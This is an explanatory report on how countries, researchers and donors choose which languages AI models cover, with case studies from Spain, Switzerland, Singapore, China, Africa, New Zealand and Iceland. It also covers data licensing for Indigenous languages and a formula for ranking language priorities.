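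The concern about access is reasonable for services such as tax, health and identity, which a government can't easily suspend while it looks for a new supplier. But India could address part of this concern without training models from scratch. If it runs a foreign open model on computers in India, users' data can stay in the country and the developer can't switch the model off. Sarvam's new service sells access to foreign models as well as the company's own. A national model would still leave India dependent on other countries, since most of the chips used to train it come from abroad.

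The cost argument has better evidence, at least for languages with unusual scripts, such as Santali, which Sarvam's tokeniser handles efficiently. Small models can also work without an internet connection. Dhīr, another IndiaAI model, has versions with 2 billion and 5 billion parameters that can run on a phone. But a cheap model is good value only if its answers are good enough, and developers outside India could offer both advantages too.

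Raghavan also says that AI for India must work by voice and in people's own languages, and that almost 57% of people prefer to use it that way. Hundreds of millions of Indians still have basic phones, on which a voice call is the most practical way to reach an AI model. AI4Bharat recorded some of its speech over ordinary phone lines for this reason. Its 2024 comparison had no results from foreign systems for Bodo, Kashmiri, Konkani, Manipuri or Santali, which shows that companies had left a gap.

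Raghavan concedes that foreign models have become better in Indian languages. This improvement is the main argument against spending public money on Indian rivals, and it is strongest for Hindi, Bengali and the other languages that Anthropic and OpenAI already work on. If India's models are no better in those languages, the remaining reasons to fund them are independence and price. A national programme has less competition in Bodo or Gondi, but it also has the least data for them.

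Recordings are a safer investment than a model, because they remain useful when a better model comes out. AI4Bharat and VAANI let anyone use their data, including commercially, so Google or OpenAI can train on speech that India's government helped pay for. This weakens the argument from independence, but it may give Santali speakers a better model sooner.

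## How other countries choose languages

India's programmes mostly follow its list of scheduled languages. Spain and Switzerland also start with official languages, though the Swiss model includes some 1,800 others. Singapore builds models for a whole region, China puts Mandarin first, and in much of Africa volunteers and foreign donors choose the languages. Most published work in the added languages concerns what models can do, and much less concerns safety.

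### Spain's four official languages

In January 2025 Spain's government launched ALIA, a family of open models that the Barcelona Supercomputing Center builds for Spanish, Catalan, Basque and Galician. Spanish is official throughout the country and the other three in their own regions. The centre trained its first models, called Salamandra, on text in 35 European languages. To raise the share of Spain's four languages, it included their text twice and used only half of the English text.

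Basque has been the hardest of the four. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) compares several models on Belebele, a set of reading questions, each with four possible answers. One of the strongest scored 93.6% in English, 90.2% in Catalan, 89.3% in Galician and 81.1% in Basque. A weaker one scored 72.8% in both Catalan and Galician but only 38.2% in Basque. Catalan and Galician benefit from being close to Spanish and Portuguese, while Basque has no known relatives.

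The central government had put €3.4 million into ALIA by April 2026, according to Praza Pública's *O Estado garante máis fondos* (2026), though the figure appears to cover only the Galician part. The Spanish and Basque governments plan to spend €10.5 million on Basque by 2028, according to Agence Bretagne Presse's *L'intelligence artificielle apprendra le basque* (2026). Basque has less than half as many speakers as Galician, so speaker numbers do not explain the difference.

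Regional governments also run their own projects. The Galician government funds Proxecto Nós, which in September 2026 presented a tool for testing how well large models represent Galician and its culture, according to CiTIUS's *O Proxecto Nós presenta no Parlamento Europeo unha ferramenta pioneira* (2026).

ALIA's four languages do not include Asturian or Aragonese, which are not official anywhere. Nor do they include Aranese, a variety of Occitan with a few thousand speakers, although it is official in Catalonia. Separate projects partly cover these languages. *Teaching a Multilingual Translation Model Regional Varieties* (2026) adapts an existing translation model to all three, and Linguatec IA, a cross-border project for the languages of the Pyrenees, presented its results for Aranese in November 2026.

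The Barcelona centre left safety training until later. When it released its first Salamandra chat models in 2024, it warned that it had not yet trained them to avoid sensitive topics.

### Apertus and its 1,811 languages

Switzerland has four national languages: German, French, Italian and Romansh. Its open model, Apertus, comes from two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre, according to the Swiss AI Initiative. So researchers, rather than ministers, made most of the decisions about languages.

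*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of the model, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 40% of them non-English. For the other languages, the team used FineWeb2, a collection by Penedo and colleagues, and kept every language in it at roughly its natural frequency. They therefore didn't have to decide how much Romansh to include relative to Yoruba, but this carried the web's imbalance between languages into the model.

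The figure of 1,811 languages overstates the coverage, because FineWeb2 has very little usable text in most of them. Hernández-Cano and colleagues had material in 149 languages for the later training on example answers.

Official status mattered at that later stage, when the team added a special set of Romansh examples. Bilingual raters gave version 1.5 a score of 77.1 out of 100 for translating German into Sursilvan, a regional variety of Romansh, compared with 51.8 for the first version, according to persoenlich.com's *Lia Rumantscha* (2026). Lia Rumantscha, the umbrella organisation for Romansh speakers, attributes the improvement to training material and research from a translation system that the University of Zurich had built for it. A small language backed by an organisation and a university could thus get far more attention than its share of the web would suggest.

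Including Romansh also means choosing which of its varieties to include. *Translation Asymmetry in LLMs as a Data Augmentation Factor* (2026) recruited native speakers of six varieties to judge translations, but the improved Apertus score covers only Sursilvan.

The safety work covered fewer languages. Hernández-Cano and colleagues trained programs to detect toxic text in nine languages, including German, French and Italian, and removed the worst-scoring 5% of documents in each. They had no toxicity filter for Romansh or the other 1,800 or so languages. They also wrote a charter of principles to guide answers on contested subjects and released preference data for Africa, so their alignment training went beyond Swiss concerns.

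In use, the results have been mixed. Ibrahim (2025), in *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts*, reported that Apertus reproduces biases found in large commercial models. By September 2026 people had downloaded it over four million times, but weaknesses on key tasks still made it less competitive, according to Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*

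### Singapore builds for its neighbours

Singapore's official languages are English, Malay, Mandarin and Tamil, but its state-funded model family, SEA-LION, is meant for South-East Asia as a whole. AI Singapore's *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes the latest version. The team took two open models from the American chip maker Nvidia and continued their pretraining on questions and answers, reasoning, computer code and translations.

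The developers gave each dataset a weight that determined how often the model drew on it. The table shows each language's total weight for instruction data and translations, plus a set of medical questions for Thai. The scores are for the larger model before and after the team adapted it, and a score of zero means the model did no better than guessing.

| Language | Weight | Overall, before | Overall, after | Safety, before | Safety, after |
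|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 12 | 70.8 | 73.1 | 55.2 | 49.3 |
| Malay | 12 | 68.7 | 73.3 | 21.4 | 34.7 |
| Vietnamese | 12 | 55.3 | 70.4 | 47.4 | 47.5 |
| Tamil | 12 | 21.8 | 56.4 | 0 | 65.6 |
| Burmese | 12 | 5.0 | 31.4 | 0 | 10.2 |
| Thai | 4.5 | 56.6 | 68.7 | 30.4 | 32.3 |
| Filipino | 0 | 66.9 | 71.0 | 45.2 | 41.9 |

Filipino had no data in this stage but still gained more than Indonesian. It received an equal share of the later instruction training and benefited from what the model learned in other languages. The model improved most in Tamil and Burmese, where Nvidia's model had been weakest.

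The weights are very uneven outside these seven languages. Khmer and Lao have a weight of 2. Javanese, with nearly 70 million speakers, has 0.25, a forty-eighth of Indonesian's. The published breakdown omits Cebuano, which has about 20 million speakers in the Philippines. The tests don't cover Khmer, Lao or Javanese, so the published scores don't show how much the training helped with those languages.

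Coverage also changes from one version to the next. *OpenSeal* (2026) lists 11 languages, including Filipino, Khmer and Lao, for one earlier SEA-LION model and seven for another.

Starting from Nvidia's models made the project cheap. Based on the published chip numbers and running times, training both sizes took about 13,000 GPU hours, which would cost about $40,000 at an assumed price of $3 an hour. This excludes salaries, data, failed attempts and the far larger sum Nvidia had already spent. Singapore's wider programme for language models, announced in 2023, had a budget of S$70 million.

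A common rule of thumb shows how much more it takes to start from scratch:

computing ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Training the larger Apertus model took an estimated 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations (6 × 70 billion parameters × 15 trillion tokens). Continuing the pretraining of both SEA-LION models took about 5 × 10²¹, roughly 1/1,200 as many.

Singapore made this saving but also inherited Nvidia's tokeniser, which splits Khmer, Lao and Tamil into about five times as many tokens as SEA-LION's previous one did. The new model is more capable, but the extra tokens make it slower and more expensive for Tamil speakers in Singapore to use in their language.

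The developers describe no training aimed specifically at safety. The safety test measures whether a model can recognise harmful or culturally inappropriate messages, not whether it refuses to help with them. After training, the larger model was worse at recognising such messages in Indonesian and Filipino. The smaller model did no better than guessing in Burmese and Tamil, both before training and after it. Facebook once failed to recognise hate speech in Burmese, so the region has good reason to want this fixed.

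### China's minority languages

*CINO* (2022), which presents an early model for minority languages, estimates that China has "more than 80" languages, while *How Chinese are Chinese Language Models?* (2024) puts the estimate at 129 languages and dialects. Four minority languages appear on the country's banknotes: Mongolian, Tibetan, Uyghur and Zhuang.

*How Chinese are Chinese Language Models?* found that the Chinese government's main AI policies in 2024 did not mention minority languages, and found no sign that the state was promoting or discouraging them in open models. *Do Chinese models speak Chinese languages?* (2025) found that some Chinese models could not even recognise Uyghur or Kazakh, and reported no signs of investment. This last claim is too strong if it includes research. Peking University built a large public collection of Tibetan, Uyghur, Kazakh and Mongolian text, described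 in *MC²* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2023), and state bodies helped pay for a new set of tests by a team at Minzu University of China.

That team, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity in Unity, Theory in Practice*, tested 14 models in Tibetan, Mongolian and Uyghur. They left out Zhuang, the language of China's largest minority, because good data was too hard to find. These are the scores out of 100 on general tasks such as reading, classifying text and mathematics:

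| Model | Tibetan | Mongolian | Uyghur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 71.5 | 64.6 | 68.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 66.3 | 42.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.1 (OpenAI) | 60.0 | 30.4 | 67.4 |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | 51.6 | 38.7 | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 47.8 | 28.3 | 48.3 |

Google's and Anthropic's models did better than both Chinese ones in all three of China's minority languages. All these models are about a year old, but the ranking suggests that Chinese companies had not made these languages a priority. The models scored lowest in Mongolian, probably because people in China write it in the traditional vertical script, while most Mongolian text online comes from the country of Mongolia, where people mainly use Cyrillic. The models also scored 11 to 14 points lower on questions about the minorities' own culture and knowledge than on translated general-knowledge questions.

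Li and colleagues also included multiple-choice safety tests, which they translated from Chinese. The tests cover discrimination, commercial rules, people's rights, the safety of services, and "value alignment". These categories match those in China's rules for generative AI, which treat content that undermines national unity as a violation of values. A high score in Uyghur may therefore partly reflect how well a model follows the state's political line.

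The scores are also erratic. Mistral's small model scored 68.6 on safety in Uyghur but only 25.4 on the general tasks, so it probably did not understand many of the questions for which its answers were rated safe.

School policy works against any benefit these tools might bring. In 2020 the authorities in Inner Mongolia switched several subjects from Mongolian to Mandarin, and parents kept their children at home in protest. United Nations experts said in 2023 that about a million Tibetan children were in boarding schools that taught mainly in Mandarin. A recent law on ethnic unity makes Mandarin the language of education and government and requires it to have the more prominent place on public signs that also use a minority language, according to *Do Chinese models speak Chinese languages?*

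China's government has a reason to want good Uyghur and Tibetan software even though its schools discourage the languages. A censor who doesn't read Uyghur can use translation software to check posts, and speech recognition makes recorded calls searchable. Human Rights Watch reported in 2017 that police in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region, had bought systems for collecting voice samples, and that iFlytek, a leading speech technology company, was working with China's Ministry of Public Security. The United States restricted exports to iFlytek in 2019 over abuses in Xinjiang. In December 2025 the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which gets much of its money from governments, reported that Chinese researchers were developing models in minority languages to monitor public opinion.

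This is good evidence of purchases and intentions, but it does not show how often police use language models on Uyghur or Tibetan messages, or how well the models work. The same tool can also serve different ends, as when Li and colleagues used iFlytek's software to digitize printed Uyghur books for their tests. Where police can use language models to read what people write, a better model may leave Uyghur speakers worse off, and test scores do not measure that harm.

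### Researchers and donors in Africa

Many African states have no large programme for language AI, so researchers and donors make most of the choices. Masakhane, a network of African researchers who mostly work on languages they speak, began in 2019. Its first dataset for recognising names in text, published in 2021, covered ten languages, including Hausa, Luo and Wolof. Members later built the IrokoBench tests. In 2025 Google's charitable arm gave the network $3 million to develop tools in over 40 languages.

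This approach can reach languages that no ministry has picked, but it depends on a language having trained researchers with time to spare. Speakers who never went to university are unlikely to join.

African Next Voices, a project to record everyday speech, shows what a larger donor can add. With $2.2 million from the Gates Foundation, universities and other groups recorded about 9,000 hours in 18 languages in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, at roughly $240 an hour. *Swivuriso* (Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues, 2025) presents the South African part, which has about 3,000 hours in seven languages. The University of Pretoria worked on the South African recordings with a transcription company and the country's national centre for digital language resources.

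All three countries have comparatively large economies and established universities, which make such a project easier to run. Speakers in countries without similar partners, such as Chad or the Central African Republic, got nothing from it.

Donors' purposes also shape what people record. *Voice of a Continent* (2025), a survey of African speech collections, describes a collection about farming, recorded in Senegal's three most widely spoken languages, and another for financial services in Ghana. A program trained only on talk about crops will probably struggle with a patient describing chest pains. South Africa is an exception to the pattern of donors choosing the languages, since an older collection there has telephone speech in all 11 that were official at the time.

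When many projects choose languages separately, they repeatedly choose the same ones. *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Models for African Languages* (2025) gathered public recordings in 13 languages. Swahili was in four of the collections it used, while eight of the other languages were in only one each.

African Next Voices supplies recordings rather than a chatbot, so it has no score to compare with SEA-LION's or Apertus's. It also involves no alignment training.

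### Whom each way misses

Choosing by official status favours languages with a government to argue for them. Basque and Galician can get funding from both the Spanish government and their own regions, while Asturian has to rely on separate research projects. Official status may not be enough for a language with very few speakers, as Aranese shows.

A regional programme can help people whose own government has no model, as Singapore's SEA-LION does for Burmese speakers. Such programmes still tend to focus on national languages, because those have the text, tests and customers. Burmese speakers have no vote on how Singapore spends its money, and a later version of SEA-LION could drop their language.

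A state that treats minority languages as a matter of political control has the most reason to fund AI tools for the languages whose speakers it wants to monitor. Zhuang speakers have given Beijing less trouble, so they have less to fear from such tools, but they also get less help with their language.

Researchers and donors can choose a language that has no official status, and some donors start with the most widely spoken ones. None of the other approaches starts with how many people would benefit, so a language like Javanese can have more speakers than most of Europe's official languages and still be given low priority.

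## What minority-language communities ask for

Some speakers of smaller languages want AI companies to include their language in commercial models, some want to control how anyone uses their recordings and texts, and some want companies to leave the language alone. These demands can conflict, even within one community. Iceland's government gave OpenAI billions of words, while a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand kept its recordings and built its own software. The law does more to help communities get their language included than to help them control their recordings and texts, and a licence offers little protection for material already online.

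### How Te Hiku Media built a Māori speech recogniser

Te Hiku Media is a charity and radio station in the far north of New Zealand that belongs to five Māori tribes. Its archive goes back to 1990 and includes many interviews with elders who are native speakers. After digitising thousands of hours, its staff found transcribing them by hand too slow. *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (Te Hiku Media, 2022) recounts that they won a state grant in 2018 to build a speech recogniser.

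To train it, they needed recordings matched with exact text. They explained the project to elders and asked them to read phrases aloud at the station. They also needed children, middle-aged people and learners, so they ran a public campaign. In ten days, over 2,500 people signed up and read more than 200,000 phrases, producing over 300 hours of speech, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*.

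The team later expanded the training data from about 400 hours to 5,000 and switched to a newer type of model. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) reports that the word error rate fell from 27% to 10%. Te Hiku built the test itself, so these rates are not directly comparable with other companies' results.

Te Hiku once held back a new version of its speech recognition model even though it had a lower error rate. In the far north, people often pronounce "wh" as "h", so *whakarongo* ("listen") sounds like "hakarongo" but keeps its spelling. The new version sometimes wrote *whakamua* ("forward") as "haka mua", which is gibberish. Leoni and colleagues suspected that adding 930 hours of English had led the model to write every "h" sound as "h". They fixed the fault by adding about 90 hours of Māori with more regional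 variation and over 500 hours of artificial speech that mixed languages. A developer who looked only at the average error rate would have released the faulty version, which would have worked worst for the tribes that Te Hiku belongs to.

### A licence based on guardianship

Te Hiku does not release its recordings as open data. It argues that most Indigenous people lack the resources to benefit from open data, so the gains would go to others. In 2018 its general manager, Peter-Lucas Jones, objected to the American company Lionbridge, which he said wanted to translate apps into Indigenous languages and "sell that back". Lionbridge replied that technology often ignored minority languages and that its work was important for the future of Māori, according to 1News' *Free te reo language software developer upset about multinational’s forays* (2018).

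An earlier project with Google had also been disappointing. In 2017 a public campaign collected over 67,000 place names for an app to help people pronounce them. Google then told its partners that its voice software could not recognise Māori, according to Waatea News' *Māori beat Google at machine learning* (2022).

Te Hiku's licence is based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. Te Hiku looks after the recordings but does not claim to own them. It decides requests for access according to Māori custom, and any benefit must go back to the people the data came from.

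The licence also covers Te Hiku Media's software. People who upload recordings to its transcription tool, Kaituhi, remain the guardians of those recordings, but they may not use the tool to build Māori datasets or language models. Otherwise, a competitor could run its own Māori audio through Kaituhi and train a rival speech recogniser on the transcripts without needing the archive.

Te Hiku accepts similar limits on material it gets from others. Under conditions published by RNZ (2024), New Zealand's public radio broadcaster, Te Hiku's tools can use archive recordings only if nobody profits from the access and the material has already aired. The conditions also call for a check on how well the tools handle dialects and names that people no longer use.

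Not all Māori see Te Hiku as a neutral guardian. Taiuru, a Māori writer on technology, praises its work but says it had a conflict of interest when it criticised Lionbridge, because it was developing Māori language tools of its own.

### The CARE principles and an African licence

The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network of Indigenous researchers and organisations, published the CARE principles in 2019. The letters stand for four requirements:

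| Principle | What it would mean for speech recordings |
|---|---|
| Collective benefit | The community gains from the tools, not only the developer |
| Authority to control | The community decides who may use the recordings and for what |
| Responsibility | Users show how their work supports the community and its language |
| Ethics | The community's own view of harm counts, including harm to later generations |

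The CARE principles are a response to FAIR, a standard for making scientific data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. FAIR makes data easier to share but does not cover who gains from it. CARE is voluntary unless a funder, university or contract requires it.

The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License, or NOODL, turns some of these ideas into legal terms for African data. *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets* (Okorie and Omino, 2025) presents it as a response to ordinary open licences, which give a student in Kenya and a company in California the same rights. Under NOODL, people in African and other developing countries can use the data on easier terms. Users in richer countries must also share the benefits, for example by paying. Maseno University in Kenya adopted it in 2025 for data in Dholuo, the language of the Luo people, according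 to CIPIT's *NOODL*.

A foreign company could avoid location-based charges by getting the data through an African partner. Special licences can also make small datasets harder to combine. If one licence requires any combined dataset to be free for everyone and another requires foreign companies to pay, a developer cannot combine the two datasets without breaking one of the licences. *Open but Incompatible* (van Gassen, 2026) examines such conflicts among collections for low-resource African languages.

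Hailu and Ngobeni, in *Copyright Compliance and Licensing Patterns in African NLP Datasets*, reviewed 249 African language-technology projects and found them largely undocumented and unlicensed. The communities had almost no control over what developers built from their languages.

### Whether a licence can stop web scraping

A licence works best against people who ask for the data. Someone who signs an agreement with Te Hiku can be sued for breaking it, but someone who uses a program to copy a public web page has usually not agreed to anything. In 2024 a US judge ruled that Facebook's and Instagram's terms did not stop a company from collecting public data while logged out.

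Copyright applies even without an agreement, but it protects particular recordings and texts, not a language. In 2012 the Tasmanian Aboriginal Centre asked Wikipedia to remove an article about palawa kani, a language that Aboriginal Tasmanians had reconstructed. The Wikimedia Foundation refused, arguing that copyright can't be used to stop people from using or discussing a language. Even for recordings and texts, the copyright often belongs to a broadcaster, researcher or author rather than the community.

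Even copyright owners may be unable to stop companies from training AI on their work. In June 2025 a US judge ruled that Anthropic's use of books to train its models was fair use, but that collecting pirated copies was not. EU law lets developers copy material they can lawfully access unless the owner has reserved the rights in a form that software can read. An owner would also have to prove that a model was trained on a particular recording, and most companies do not publish their training data.

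OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper shows how little control a community has once its recordings are online. OpenAI trained it on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours of Māori, according to *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023). In *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*, Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023) objected on behalf of Te Hiku's language project. In a passage quoted by Willison (2023), they asked who had given OpenAI the data and the right to build on it.

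A user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face then proposed retraining Whisper without Māori (mmitchell, in *Māori language governance & removal*). OpenAI's next large version of Whisper, released in November 2023, could still transcribe Māori.

Te Hiku's best protection is to keep the archive on its own computers. This does not protect what it broadcasts or puts online, and a radio station has to do both if it wants people to hear the language.

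### Icelandic in OpenAI's models

Icelandic is a small language but not a minority one, and its speakers have a state to negotiate for it. From 2019 the government paid for text collections, recordings and software, and released them under licences that let anyone use them commercially. In May 2022 Iceland's president led a delegation to American technology companies, and the visit resulted in a partnership between OpenAI and the Icelandic company Miðeind.

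OpenAI's *Government of Iceland* reports that forty volunteers helped train GPT-4. For each prompt, the model wrote four answers, and a volunteer chose the best and corrected it. OpenAI then trained the model on the results. *The Icelandic Approach* (2024), from Iceland's Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs, reports that OpenAI had also received over 4 billion words of Icelandic text by September 2024.

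OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4 still made mistakes after the first round of this training. In October 2023, vthorsteinsson reported in *Added Icelandic inflection eval; JsonMatch eval function* that the model could not reliably put an adjective and a noun into Icelandic's four cases, which native speakers do without effort.

A year later Ármannsson, Ingimundarson and Sigurðsson (2025), in *An Icelandic Linguistic Benchmark for Large Language Models*, ran a larger grammar test with 1,160 items that native speakers had written by hand:

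| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 63.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 62.3% |
| GPT-4o | 72.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.2% |

About 70% of the items are yes-or-no questions, so GPT-4's score is not far above what guessing would give. The ministry says OpenAI used the Icelandic text in GPT-4 Turbo and every later model, but GPT-4 Turbo did no better than GPT-4. GPT-4o did clearly better, and it also had a new tokeniser, which the ministry says Miðeind's feedback helped improve.

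It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the partnership. No one has published a comparison of the same model with and without the Icelandic training, and the best score went to a model from Anthropic, which was not part of the partnership. Anthropic could also have used the open Icelandic text, but has not said whether it did.

Models' grammar has since improved more than their local knowledge. In mid-2025, the best scores on Miðeind's *Icelandic LLM leaderboard* were 90.8% for putting words into the right case and 52.7% for answering questions about Icelandic culture and history.

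Some other Icelandic tests are too poor to be useful. Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, checked samples by hand and found that under 10% of the questions were free of errors in a machine-translated MMLU, and none were in a machine-translated HellaSwag, a test of common sense. In a reading test supposedly translated by humans, one answer was *kalkúnn*, the bird, where the original meant the country Turkey.

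Icelandic authors worried that free copies of their books would reduce their sales and that models would imitate their style. The Writers' Union and the state language programme agreed to cut books into fragments of about 500 words, shuffle them and leave out authors' names by default. A model can still learn good Icelandic from the fragments, but nobody can easily reassemble a novel. Shuffling would be less useful for a sacred text if the community objects to outsiders reading any of it.

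The Welsh government has also chosen inclusion. It is working with OpenAI to create open collections of Welsh text, according to Maginative's *Welsh Government Partners with OpenAI to improve Welsh language ChatGPT*.

### Why some people want their language left out

Recordings may contain sacred or private material, such as genealogies, ceremonies or hunting places, that a community may share only with certain members. For some Māori the voice itself matters, whatever the words. Taiuru writes that a voice has a life force and a spirit, and that once someone records it, the speaker can never get it back.

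Another reason is poor machine-written text, which has already damaged several small Wikipedias. Ingimundarson and colleagues note that, in extreme cases, a model's version can reverse the meaning of the original. Elders who can correct a learner's mistakes have no way to correct a chatbot used by thousands of learners.

People also object when outsiders profit from a language that governments once punished them for speaking. In 2006 Mapuche leaders in Chile tried to take Microsoft to court for producing Windows in their language, Mapudungun, without their permission. Better software for a minority language can also be dangerous where police monitor its speakers, as they do Uyghur and Tibetan speakers in China.

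Refusal also has drawbacks for the community. *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* acknowledges that people who lock knowledge away to protect it may also keep it from their own descendants. According to Te Hiku, 84% of its tribes' members live outside the Far North, so most depend on recordings and websites to hear the region's form of Māori.

It is also unclear who could refuse on behalf of a whole language. Melissa Omino, who helped create NOODL, distinguishes the people who keep a language alive from those who build datasets in it, and argues that communities should own the data, not just consent to its use (Digital Watch's *New Data Governance Models for African Nlp Ecosystems*). Five tribes can govern Te Hiku, but tens of millions of Hausa speakers in several countries have no similar body. If a few researchers or elders refuse for everyone, their decision also binds speakers who disagree,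 such as a teenager who wants a chatbot that speaks Hausa well.

### What minority-language law offers

The European Charter for Regional or Minority Languages, a 1992 treaty, covers languages traditionally spoken in a country, such as Welsh in the UK, but not migrants' languages or dialects of the official language. A government that ratifies it must follow general principles for all the languages it covers. For the languages the government chooses to protect more strongly, it must also accept at least 35 specific commitments, for example on schools, courts and broadcasting.

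Under the European Charter for Regional or Minority Languages, experts visit each member country and report on what it has done, but speakers cannot use the Charter to take a government to an international court. France signed the Charter but never ratified it, because the French Constitutional Council found parts of it unconstitutional. The Charter therefore does not protect Breton or Occitan in France.

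In March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, the Charter's expert committee adopted a statement on AI, the Council of Europe's *promotion of regional or minority languages through artificial intelligence* (2022). The committee encourages states to include regional or minority languages in digital policy, support research on AI for them, and plan the use of AI with speakers and companies. It also recommends developing legal and administrative vocabulary in each language.

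The statement supports inclusion but does not mention consent, ownership or a right to refuse. It treats collecting language data as something to encourage. Te Hiku would find little in it to use against a scraper, even if the Charter applied in New Zealand.

The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples comes closer to the demand for control. Under Article 31, Indigenous peoples have the right to control their oral traditions and literature and their intellectual property in them. But the declaration is not a binding treaty, and a company's duties depend on national law.

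New Zealand law recognises the Māori language as a treasure that belongs to the Māori people, according to Kukutai (2024). OpenAI trained Whisper on Māori recordings despite this recognition. *Digital Colonisation 2.0* (Husband, 2026) reports that Māori experts were still calling in June 2026 for stronger protection against what they see as a new form of colonisation.

### Whether restricting data holds a language back

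The main objection to restricting data is that it keeps a language low-resource. If companies cannot train on the best recordings, phones and chatbots will keep working poorly in the language, and young speakers will use English instead. Iceland's government chose open licences because it wanted Icelandic in as many products as possible.

Te Hiku answers that keeping control of the data helped it collect them. It credits its success to the trust it had built with Māori communities, and people recorded phrases under a licence that promised to use them for the benefit of Māori. This is plausible, but Te Hiku did not test whether fewer people would have taken part under an open licence. Te Hiku can also cite Google's failed project as evidence that sharing data with a large company does not guarantee a useful product.

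ElevenLabs reports word error rates in Māori of 36.5% for Whisper Large v3, 42.3% for Google's Gemini Flash 2 and 15.6% for its own Scribe on FLEURS, a public test. All three models are now old, and ElevenLabs was promoting Scribe. But if 15.6% is about right, a company can make a fairly good Māori speech recogniser without Te Hiku's archive. In that case, restricting the archive may harm Māori speakers less than critics fear, but it also gives Te Hiku less bargaining power.

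Speakers might also want more than a speech recogniser. Te Hiku's software can transcribe an elder's interview, but it can't explain a medical letter in Māori as a chatbot could. Māori speakers still largely depend on other developers' models for that.

Few communities could follow Te Hiku's example. Te Hiku had an archive going back three decades, government grants, 11 people working on data science and a powerful computer bought at half price. A community with a few hours of recordings and no engineers would have little to build with if it turned companies away. It could still keep its sacred recordings private and offer a company recordings of everyday speech, in return for payment and a chance to test the model before release.

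## Rules for deciding which language comes next

Choosing languages for an AI project means weighing how many people speak a language against how badly models serve it. A formula published in 2021 makes this tradeoff explicit. It can rank Bhojpuri above both Hindi and Santali, but only if Bhojpuri counts as a separate language. AI companies promised in February 2026 to test their models in more languages, without saying which ones or how many. Speech recordings and a basic safety test for one language would cost roughly $150,000, a small sum for a large AI company.

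### A formula for priorities

Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, proposed a single score for how well a technology serves the world's languages:

M = Σ w × u

Here u is the technology's usefulness in one language, from 0 (useless) to 1 (as good as possible). Blasi and colleagues calculate it by dividing a test score by the best possible score. The weight w is how much the language counts, and Σ means adding up the results for all languages. The weight depends on the number of speakers, n:

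w = n^τ ÷ (the sum of n^τ for all languages)

Choosing the exponent τ is a value judgement. Setting τ = 1 counts every speaker equally, so large languages dominate, while at τ = 0 all languages count equally, however few people speak them.

India's 2011 census counted 528.3 million Hindi speakers, including Bhojpuri speakers, and about 7.4 million Santali speakers. The table shows how much the same gain in usefulness counts in each language, compared with Santali:

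| Language | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi, including Bhojpuri | 72 | 8.5 | 1 |
| Hindi, without Bhojpuri | 65 | 8.1 | 1 |
| Bhojpuri | 6.9 | 2.6 | 1 |
| Santali | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Blasi and colleagues looked for the languages where improvement would raise M most. Setting τ = 1 favoured Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish, intermediate values favoured large but poorly served languages such as Amharic, Yoruba and Oromo, and values near 0 favoured very small ones such as North Sami and Warlpiri. No calculation can settle which τ is right. *GlobalBench* (2023), which tracks progress across languages, avoids the choice by reporting results for both τ = 1 and τ = 0.

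### What changes when Bhojpuri counts separately

At τ = 1, counting Bhojpuri separately from Hindi leaves their combined weight unchanged, because the total number of speakers is the same. At τ = 0.5 their combined weight rises by about a quarter, and at τ = 0 it doubles. The less weight a funder gives to speaker numbers, the more the result depends on who decides what counts as a language.

Separating Bhojpuri from Hindi also changes the usefulness score. Suppose a model scores 0.9 in Hindi and 0.4 in Bhojpuri. If Bhojpuri speakers count as Hindi speakers, all 528 million people appear to have a model that scores 0.9. The true average is 0.85, and the combined count hides the lower score for 50 million Bhojpuri speakers. The same problem exists within other languages. In an older test of question answering, Blasi and colleagues found usefulness about 10% lower for coastal Swahili speakers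 in Tanzania than for speakers in Kenya.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula does not include cost. A funder with a fixed budget would want to compare:

value per dollar = w × gain in u ÷ cost

Models already do well in Hindi, so more money may achieve little there. Suppose the same sum would raise usefulness by 0.001 in Hindi, 0.05 in Bhojpuri and 0.1 in Santali. These gains are invented, and the table again sets Santali's result to 1:

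| Language | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi, without Bhojpuri | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Bhojpuri | 3.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Santali | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Bhojpuri comes first at τ = 1 and τ = 0.5. If the funder uses a list that puts Bhojpuri under Hindi, nobody considers Bhojpuri, and Santali comes first at every value of τ.

It also matters whether speakers know a second language that models handle better. Most Icelanders can use a chatbot in English, while many Gondi speakers know no language that models handle well. A funder could count only speakers who have no such second language. But bilingual communities would then lose support for their own language because they had learned another, which would add to the pressure to switch to it.

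The formula also treats all errors alike. A wrong medicine dose in one language may lower u by the same amount as a wrong film title in another. A health ministry would do better to calculate u from health questions alone and count dangerous answers separately.

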